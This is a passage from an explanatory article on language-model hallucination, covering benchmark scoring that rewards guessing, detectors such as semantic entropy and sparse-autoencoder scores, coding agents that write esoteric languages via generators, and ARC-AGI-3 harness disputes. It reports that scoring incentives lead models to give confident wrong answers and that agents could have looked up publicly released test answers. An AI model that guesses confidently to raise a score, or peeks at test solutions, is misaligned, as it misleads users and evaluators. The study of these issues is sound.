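If the model were running out of capacity, a million random identifiers should have done as much damage as a million realistic names. A general habit of guessing should also have appeared in both cases, because the model had to answer questions about unknown places in each. The experiment doesn't fully rule out a habit, though, since a model could learn to guess about identifiers like "Loc_fcfb46ee" without also guessing about ordinary names.

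Kaplan and colleagues also count any wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. This measures forgetting, whereas Kang and colleagues studied what a model writes about things it never learned, so both explanations can be right. Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the forgetting by adding a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy. This reduced forgetting from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well. When the researchers updated only the attention layers, the model also kept most of its old facts, but it learned only about 1% of the new ones.

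### What tests reward

Even when a model has some ability to abstain, benchmarks give developers a reason not to encourage it. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever $p > 0$.

Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first abstains on the other 400 and scores 600. The second guesses, gets a tenth of those 400 right and scores 640, but it also makes 360 false statements. Anyone who ranks the models by score will prefer the second.

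The same arithmetic applies when the score is a reward in training. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, giving 2 points for a correct answer and subtracting 3 for a wrong one. As questions became less familiar, the models increasingly guessed at random if abstaining also lost 3 points, but increasingly abstained if it scored 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct earns $2p-3(1-p)=5p-3$ points on average, which is better than losing 3 points whenever $p$ is above 0, but better than 0 only when $p$ is above 60%.

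Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to choose such a threshold openly. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $k$ points and abstaining earns 0, then answering is worthwhile when

$$p-k(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

To place this threshold at a chosen confidence $t$, set $k/(1+k)=t$ and solve for $k$. The answer is $k=t/(1-t)$.

| Answer only if confidence is above | Penalty for a wrong answer |
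|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 point |
| 75% | 3 points |
| 90% | 9 points |

(The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2 points, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.)

They propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question, so that a single model can adjust to each threshold and do well at all of them. Without a stated penalty, developers have to guess how cautious their models should be, and no model will suit every penalty. They also want the rule in the main benchmarks, not only in special hallucination tests, because making a model more cautious may raise its score on one hallucination test but lower it on all the other benchmarks.

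A fine-tuning experiment by Gekhman and colleagues shows how much the choice of grading can matter. They trained PaLM 2-S twice on a set of facts, half of which it already knew, once with all the correct answers and once with "I don't know" as the answer for the facts it didn't know. The first model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The second answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. The table gives these results as shares of all the questions and scores them in two ways.

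| Fine-tuned on | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% | 43.0 | −14.0 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% | 36.3 | 13.9 |

Abstaining removed more than half of the wrong answers, but it also removed about 7 correct answers per 100 questions. A benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers would therefore rank the abstaining model lower. A penalty of only 0.2 points per wrong answer would be enough to reverse the ranking.

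Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten prominent benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. These included GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which test expert knowledge, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates answers on a scale from 1 to 10, but its guidelines suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Language models used as graders may also mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

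The argument about grading shows that developers have an incentive to let models guess, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from that incentive. Kalai and colleagues didn't test whether different grading would reduce hallucination. The experiments by Kang and colleagues are the closest evidence, but they used one fairly small model and short answers. Models newer than the ones in these studies still hallucinate. In the *Beyond Questions* tests, about a third of the claims that GPT-5.4 made about its subjects were wrong. Penalties for wrong answers can reduce such errors only to the extent that a model's confidence matches its chance of being right.

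## Can anyone tell when a prompt is unfamiliar to a model?

Software can often detect that an input is unusual for a model, or that the model is unsure of its answer, but neither means the answer is wrong. *At the Edge of Understanding* tested OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model answered about 91% of the questions correctly, and about 86% when 5% of the words contained typos. A detector that flagged every question in the altered test would flag about 14 wrong answers and 86 correct ones per 100 questions. The model would probably have got about nine of those 14 wrong even without the typos.

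Models also get familiar questions wrong, for instance by repeating a popular misconception, so it matters whether a detector measures how unusual the input is or how uncertain the model is about its answer.

### Token probabilities

The simplest detectors use the probabilities that a model already computes. Perplexity turns the average loss per token into a single score for a text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)\right)$$

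Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the text. A perplexity of 1 means that the model assigned every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 10 means that its predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

A fluent but false sentence can have a good perplexity score because perplexity averages over all tokens, and most tokens depend on grammar and style, while only a few state the fact. Suppose a model invents a birthday in a ten-token sentence. It gives nine tokens a probability of 95% each and the date, counted as one token, a probability of 1/365. The perplexity is about 1.9. A true sentence in unusual wording, with a probability of 40% for every token, has a worse perplexity of 2.5.

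Perplexity is also a poor guide to whether the input is unusual, because some text is easy to predict even when it comes from a new source. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) tested a model trained to summarize one collection of news articles. The model's perplexity was lower on CNN and Daily Mail articles, which came from outside that collection, than on articles from the collection.

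Token probabilities are more useful when a detector also looks at the least certain tokens. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) score an answer by combining its average and highest token entropy. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. On eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, the score needed only one answer per question and did about as well as methods that generate several. In longer solutions, *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that entropy jumped where a chain of thought first went wrong.

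### Semantic entropy

Another way to find out whether a model is guessing is to ask it the same question several times. A guessed answer is likely to change, but a known one may also come out in different words each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning before they measure how much the answers vary. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a language model makes this judgment. The score is the entropy of the groups:

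$$\text{SE}=-\sum_{c}P(c)\log P(c)$$

$P(c)$ is the total probability the model gives to the answers in group $c$, rescaled so that the totals for all groups add up to 1. When a company doesn't disclose these probabilities, the share of samples in each group works about as well.

Suppose we ask ten times where an obscure botanist was born. Seven answers name Lyon, two name Geneva and one names Turin. Using the shares and natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is

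$$-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.25+0.32+0.23=0.80$$

The score would be 0 if all ten answers named the same city and about 2.30 if each named a different one. Without the grouping, ten different wordings would also score 2.30, even if they all named Lyon. Someone still has to decide whether 0.80 is high enough to distrust the answer. The score would be the same whether Lyon was right or wrong.

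Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and open models. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and 1 is a perfect score. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

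The grouping sometimes goes wrong. When asked when a television service launched, the model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in separate groups, so it wrongly flagged a correct answer. The method also needs extra steps for longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and then sampled new answers to those questions.

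Semantic entropy is meant to detect errors that change from one sample to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. If a model repeats the same mistake every time, its semantic entropy is 0 and the method misses the mistake. Farquhar made this point in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), adding that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. This limitation matters on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, while classifiers that read the model's internal values scored between 0.77 and 0.92.

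A false statement can also make later ones harder to detect. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. False claims that directly followed another false claim had 28–34% lower entropy than the first in a run, and were nearly four times as common. Chakrabarti attributes this to the model treating its first false statement as given and continuing fluently from it. The result comes from a single preprint on small models, but it is a reason to check long answers claim by claim, without the earlier text in the prompt.

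Another problem is that ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduced the number of samples needed by an average of 41% with a better statistical estimate. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids sampling at the time of use. It trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal values, with some loss of accuracy.

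### From familiar to unfamiliar text

A model's internal values can contain information that its answers don't reflect. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Slobodkin and colleagues, who found signs that models internally tell apart questions with and without answers, even when they make up an answer to a question that has none.

The researchers behind *At the Edge of Understanding* looked for a sign that the input itself is unusual. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a model's internal values at one layer by adding together a few items from a large set of learned patterns. These patterns are called features, and many of them correspond to a recognizable concept. If a text is like the training data, a few common features should be enough to rebuild its values. If it is unusual, the autoencoder may need more features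 or rarer ones, or may rebuild the values badly. The study's energy score combines these signs:

$$F(\mathbf x)=\frac{\lVert \mathbf x-D\mathbf z\rVert^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $\mathbf x$ is the list of internal values at one token, $D\mathbf z$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and $s$ is the median reconstruction error on training text. $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples that activate it. A feature active in 1% of examples adds about 4.6 times its strength to the score, and one active in half of them adds nothing.

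The main test used a version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters, trained from scratch on the TinyStories corpus. Because that corpus has no typos, the researchers could make text gradually less familiar by adding a typo to a growing share of the words. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the average number of active features in the sixth layer rose almost steadily, by nearly 30%. The score also varied with style, averaging 528 on the training stories, 558 on modern poetry and 600 on Shakespeare.

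The table gives the AUROC for telling texts with typos from clean ones. Mahalanobis distance, an older measure, is how far the model's internal values for a text are from their average over the training texts, adjusted for how much those values normally vary.

| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
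| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score is clearly better than entropy, and somewhat better than the older distance when typos are less common. The scores of clean and altered stories overlapped more in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model trained on web text. The researchers think this is because Llama had already seen many typos.

It is much less certain how well the score predicts failure. On MMLU, typos in 5% of the words reduced Llama's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose as the researchers added typos. But these are averages over the whole test. The study shows that the score detects unusual text, but it doesn't report whether the questions with the highest scores were the ones Llama got wrong.

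Accuracy also didn't fall in proportion to the number of typos. GPT-4o mini's accuracy dropped from 82.1% to 74.9% with typos in 5% of the words, but only to 68.8% with typos in 75%. Some of the loss may have come from questions that the models had memorized but no longer recognized with typos. On a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions from training data, GPT-4o mini lost about 6 points at the highest typo rate, compared with 13 on the original.

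### Familiar names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found other features that respond to whether a model recognizes a particular name, such as that of an athlete or a film. By changing the strength of these features, the researchers could make a chat model refuse questions about subjects it recognized or invent facts about ones it didn't. They had trained the autoencoders on the base model, so post-training seems to have built the refusals on a distinction the model learned in pretraining.

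Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions about unfamiliar names. By default, a question activates a group of features that leads the model to say it lacks the information. When the question is about a well-known person, features for known entities suppress this refusal. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about the unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

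The same thing can happen without any intervention. If a person's name is familiar to the model but little else about them is, the known-entity features may still suppress the refusal, and the model then produces a plausible guess. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for example, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. A familiar name can activate the features even if the model hasn't learned the particular fact requested. Li found a similar gap in models that could name famous places but not the years those places were founded or opened.

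This account is incomplete. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts.

### Detectors on unfamiliar ground

A detector trained on examples of right and wrong answers can fail on new data, just as a language model can. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, a classifier that used the model's internal values did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy needs no such training. A probe that estimates it must be trained, but *Semantic Entropy Probes* reports that its probes transferred to new tasks better than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct.

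Changing the domain can reverse a detector's judgments. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained detectors on the activity of individual neurons. In one model, a detector trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions, so reversing all its rankings would have given 0.79. Detectors transferred somewhat between law and science, but the paper concludes that each new domain needs its own labelled examples.

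Detectors that read internal values have even more trouble when the model changes. *CHORD* (2026) tested three of them, including semantic entropy probes, on Llama, Qwen and Ministral models with about 8 billion parameters. Each performed well on the model it was trained for and close to chance on the others. This is unsurprising, since separately trained networks don't necessarily store the same information in the same place.

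A detector that reads only the answer avoids that problem. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained one on mathematical solutions from GPT-4o mini. The detector also worked on solutions from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but less well on those from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers called for broader training data because of its results on code.

Some trained detectors transfer between tasks. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) trained a detector on trivia questions, using how a model responds to small disturbances, and applied it unchanged to reading comprehension. The AUROC averaged between 0.72 and 0.73 and reached 0.85 for Mistral. A detector with an AUROC of 0.72 is useful, but it ranks a right answer as more doubtful than a wrong one 28% of the time.

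Even a good score needs a threshold, and a threshold chosen on one subject may not work on another. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of the answers to scientific questions contained hallucinations, compared with only 2.5% of the answers to commonsense questions. The paper measures detectors by F1, which is high only if a detector catches most of the wrong answers and raises few false alarms. With thresholds chosen on subjects with many hallucinations, detectors had an F1 of 0.06 on the commonsense questions, barely better than the score of about 0.05 from flagging every answer. This is label shift, since the main change was in how common wrong answers were. Anyone using a detector on a new subject therefore needs to check some answers by hand and reset the threshold.

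### Acting on a warning

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that when semantic entropy is high, the system can decline to answer, warn the user or look for the answer in outside sources. These responses call for different thresholds. Declining a question that the model would have got right deprives the user of a correct answer, while an unnecessary search wastes only time and money, so it makes sense to set a lower threshold for searching than for declining.

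A system can also pass the question to a stronger model. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters that chose answer D to a multiple-choice question and appeared completely certain of that token. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C. This disagreement exceeded the system's threshold, so the system handed the question to a model with 3 billion parameters, which correctly chose B.

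These two measurements can't both describe the model under the same settings. If D had a probability above 99.9%, five samples would almost always all be D. The sampling may have used a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Some of the disagreement would then come from the temperature rather than the model's uncertainty.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* proposes semantic entropy as a safety check, along with systems that answer from approved documents and refuse when those documents contain no evidence. A clinician could then review the flagged answers. Consistently wrong answers would still pass the entropy check, so it can't replace checking against a reliable source.

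Developers can use the energy score to choose fine-tuning examples before releasing a model. In the GPT-2 experiment, training on the highest-scoring texts with typos gave a loss about 3% lower than training on the lowest-scoring ones. The gain was minimal for Llama, whose training data probably already included many typos.

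## Do tools and feedback close the gap for the strongest models?

A bare model receives a prompt and returns text. Coding assistants usually put the model in a harness, software that gives it tools, files, feedback on its actions and a memory of earlier work. Developers call the model and harness together an agent. Agents can do much better than bare models on unfamiliar tasks. In two studies that used the same programming problems, GPT-5.4 failed nearly all of them as a bare model and solved nearly all of them as an agent.

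### Easy problems in strange languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 short programming problems, from adding two numbers to converting Roman numerals, to solve in five esoteric languages. People invented these languages as puzzles or jokes, and hardly anyone uses them for real work. The table shows how many public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub are tagged with each language.

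| Language | How it works | Tagged repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Python | An ordinary language, for comparison | 684,596 |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands that change numbers in a row of cells | 2,028 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 |
| Befunge-98 | Commands sit on a grid, and the program can move across it in any of four directions | 86 |
| Unlambda | Functions only, with no variables | 25 |
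| Shakespeare | Programs look like plays, and the dialogue does the arithmetic | 11 |

Python is therefore about 340 times as common as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as common as Shakespeare. Every prompt included documentation for the language, so unlike the DataAlchemy models, which had to guess what new operations meant, these models didn't have to guess what a command meant. A program counted as correct only if it passed six tests.

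GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting (xhigh) and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python. In the esoteric languages, the best result was 9 out of 80, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, and no model solved any problems in Whitespace. All the problems solved in the esoteric languages came from the easiest quarter of the set.

Extra help made little difference. Sharma and Chopra report that three worked examples raised accuracy by 0.8 points on average, but their results table implies a gain of only 0.25 points. Across 2,000 attempts in each condition, the five models together succeeded 26 times without examples and 31 times with them. The examples also came from the 80 test problems, so a model could have copied a few answers. Allowing eight attempts instead of one helped only slightly. The best results came when a model could revise its program up to five times after seeing the test inputs,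 the expected outputs and its own errors.

These languages are hard as well as rare, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone can't explain such low scores, because models have solved olympiad-level mathematics problems. But a mathematical proof is a very different kind of text from a Brainfuck program. They acknowledge that a firm answer would require inventing a language, holding its complexity fixed, and varying how much models are trained on it.

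The zero for Whitespace is also doubtful. The language ignores visible characters, but the benchmark's interpreter rejected any program that contained them, and models tended to add explanations or formatting marks. (The spaces and line breaks in that extra text would have counted as commands, so many of these programs would probably have failed anyway.)

### The same problems with tools

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on the problems, leaving out those in Unlambda because the Unlambda interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems for a language in one session, in a folder where it could keep code and notes. It could run programs any number of times on its own inputs, and it had three submissions per problem, which were checked against six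 hidden tests.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 solved 319 of 320 problems in these four languages as an agent. Its best results for each language as a bare model had totaled 16. Neither two more sessions nor a different harness for the two strongest models changed any result by more than two problems.

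The tools did much less for weaker models. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to popular Python projects, the six agents' published scores lie within 7 points of each other. Here, their averages span 88 points. (The Kimi result needs some caution, because the listed settings name a model called "kimi-k2-thinking", which may not be K2.5.)

### Programs that write programs

Brainfuck illustrates what the strongest agents did differently. A Brainfuck program moves a pointer along a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. To add the second cell to the first, a programmer can write `>[-<+>]<`. This moves the pointer right to the second cell, repeatedly subtracts 1 from that cell and adds 1 to the first until the second reaches 0, then moves the pointer back. The programmer has to keep track of the pointer's position and what each cell contains, and one misplaced symbol can make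 the rest of the program go wrong.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 avoided most of this work by writing Python programs that print Brainfuck code. In Python, the cells can have names, and a function for copying or adding can print the right symbols while tracking the pointer. Sharma and colleagues call this approach metaprogramming, and the instructions didn't suggest it.

Opus wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. The fourth problem was to add two integers, which could be negative or too large for one cell. Its first attempt, a program of 1,884 characters, failed the hidden tests. Opus then built a Python library that stored numbers as separate decimal digits. The library produced a Brainfuck program of 24,500 characters that passed every test, and Opus reused the library for later problems.

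Writing that much code directly gives a model many chances to make a mistake. If it got one character in 10,000 wrong, independently of the others, it would finish a program of this length without a mistake only about 9% of the time. A generator prints a repeated pattern the same way every time, so the model only has to get the pattern right once.

To test whether the strategy caused the success, Sharma and colleagues made the agents write the target language directly. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus from 64 to 27. Scores on Befunge-98 also fell sharply. Python wasn't essential, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 Brainfuck problems with generators written in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust, while Opus solved 63 and 55.

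The ban also took away the shell the agents used to run commands and helper scripts, so part of the drop may come from having fewer ways to test and debug. Even under the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with at most 5 as a bare model, so about a third of its improvement didn't depend on generators.

### Advice and working code

Sharma and colleagues gave three weaker agents a guide to Opus's strategy, which should help if they only lacked the idea of writing a generator. In another test, the agents also received some working code, but no solutions to the benchmark's problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

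| Agent | Language | No help | Guide | Guide and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use such code but had trouble building it. That seems right for Brainfuck, although the code also supplied much of the solution, including functions for doing arithmetic on long numbers and printing them, which many of the 80 problems require.

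The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain, because the only code the agents received for that language was a simulator for testing programs, and they could already run the benchmark's own interpreter without limit. Perhaps being able to edit the simulator and call it from their own scripts made it easier to see where a program went wrong.

More testing didn't make up for a poor strategy. When the researchers varied the number of local runs allowed per problem from 3 to unlimited, Opus improved on both languages with more runs, Sonnet improved only on Befunge-98, and Haiku stayed near zero. Opus also solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with roughly half as many tokens as Sonnet, so its advantage didn't come from writing more.

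### What changed between the studies

The jump from 16 solved problems to 319 isn't the effect of any single tool, because several conditions changed together.

| Condition | Bare models | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted output | Code in the target language only | Any files, including generators |
| Test runs | At most five rounds of revision | Unlimited local runs |
| Feedback from the scored tests | Inputs, expected outputs and errors | Number of tests passed |
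| Submissions | Final program after the last revision | Up to three |
| Token limit | 32,000 per response | 32,000 per turn, over many turns |
| Memory | None between problems | Code and notes from earlier problems |

The bare models had the advantage of seeing the scored tests after a failed attempt, but their task was harder in most other ways. The 32,000-token limit may have mattered more than it seems, because a bare model must write its whole program in one response. An agent with a generator writes a much shorter Python program, and the Brainfuck code that program prints doesn't count towards the limit.

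Sharma and colleagues also tried a stricter version for agents, with three local runs and one submission per problem. Scores fell, but the agents' ranking stayed the same. This suggests that repeated testing explains some of the gain but not the differences between models.

Two problems with the benchmark could affect either study. Sharma and Chopra released the "hidden" tests publicly with the dataset, so the agent results depend on isolated folders and instructions not to look for solutions. The documentation may also have been unreliable. A Shakespeare program that Sharma and Chopra present as verified includes the line "You are 72", which the agents' instructions list as invalid.

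### Does translation count as generalization?

GPT-5.4 still can't reliably write Brainfuck. It solved most of the problems by turning them into Python problems, and Python is among the most familiar languages in its training data. The agent arguably avoided the unfamiliar task instead of generalizing to it.

But a model can write a working generator only if it understands the target language. GPT-5.4 had to learn how Brainfuck's commands behave from a page of documentation, express that behaviour in Python and find its own mistakes. Human programmers use compilers for much the same reason, and we don't usually conclude that they don't understand the machine. The strategy also resembles the earlier example of translating English into German by way of French.

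It seems fair to call this generalization by the agent, but it depends on favourable conditions. The agents had a complete set of rules and an interpreter that showed what each program did. A doctor who asks a model about a new drug for an unusual group of patients can't give it either of these. Sharma and colleagues also don't claim that the languages are formally out of distribution, because they can't inspect the models' training data.

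### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can work out the rules for itself. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. When the ARC Prize Foundation released this version in March 2025, leading models scored in the low single digits. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. (Some competition entries also update a model's weights on each puzzle, a method called test-time training.)

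ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with simple turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. On each level that a model completes, ARC Prize compares the number of actions it took with the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players:

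$$\text{level score}=\min\left(1,\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

If the human needed 10 actions, a model that needed 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that needed 100 gets 1%. Later levels count more toward the total. A total of 7.8% therefore doesn't mean that a model finished 7.8% of the games.

At launch, every leading model scored below 1%, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which had done so well on esoteric languages as agents. ARC Prize ran the models without coding tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instructions, but it does show that success on one kind of unfamiliar task can fail to carry over to another.

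Scores then rose quickly. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July 2026 commentary by Alberto, gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released three months later. The table gives official scores, without company-specific settings.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

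### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter". EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* gave the same figures in late October 2026.

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember during a game. In the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

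This matters because a player learns the rules of a game from the results of earlier moves. A model that loses its reasoning after each action has to reconstruct what it has worked out. OpenAI had already complained about this in July, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% instead of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. (That is nearly a fivefold rise, so OpenAI's "tripled" may refer to a different baseline.)

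Sceptics doubt the headline score because of this gap. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points higher than its score in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. With reasoning off, there is presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may come from a fuller record of earlier moves.

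TNW also objects to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the scores come from different harnesses. In the official setup, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With the additional memory, it rose from 38.3%, which is OpenAI's own figure, to 99.9%. Astra scored much higher in both setups, so the harness can't explain all of its improvement.

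According to The Decoder, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that are available to every customer, as long as developers report the settings and the cost. By this standard, keeping a model's reasoning between moves is legitimate, because the setting contains nothing about the games.

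An experiment with Duke University supports this distinction. With a harness made by hand for one known game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. For the known game, people had supplied the understanding that the benchmark was supposed to test. *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, from the software vendor Strands Agents, claims that the vendor's general harness raised Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. This claim is harder to judge. ARC Prize lists self-reported results from such harnesses separately and warns against treating them as progress towards artificial general intelligence.

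### Better reasoning or more practice?

ARC Prize interprets the recent gains as real improvements in handling new situations. It found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, using its own shorthand. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the result a "meaningful step change". Opus 5 had similarly translated some games into algebra. Like the agents that wrote Python, these models did well by restating an unfamiliar problem in a familiar form, but they had to discover the rules first.

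Another possible explanation is that the games had become more familiar. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format was public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles without using the actual test games. The Decoder raises this possibility but has no direct evidence of it.

Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, give the suspicion some support. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less there than on ARC-AGI-3, and it was statistically tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on this genre of game, though his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used.

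These results are weak evidence because they come from one private benchmark and concern Opus 5, not Astra. Researchers could test the two explanations on interactive tasks that don't resemble puzzle games. Astra should keep most of its advantage on these tasks if it has become better at learning rules in general. If it has mostly just had more practice with puzzle games, its advantage should shrink as the tasks become less like them.

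## Can knowledge graphs supply the rare facts?

An agent can check a program by running it in an interpreter, but it has to look up a fact such as an obscure botanist's birthplace in a source. The standard method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and puts relevant text in the prompt, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. Models are much better at recalling facts that appeared often in their training data, but a search can find a fact that appears in the collection only once.

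Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Customized Large Language Models*, describe the usual steps. The system cuts the documents into short passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the question and retrieves the passages with the most similar vectors. A common measure of similarity between a question $q$ and a passage $d$ is

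$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

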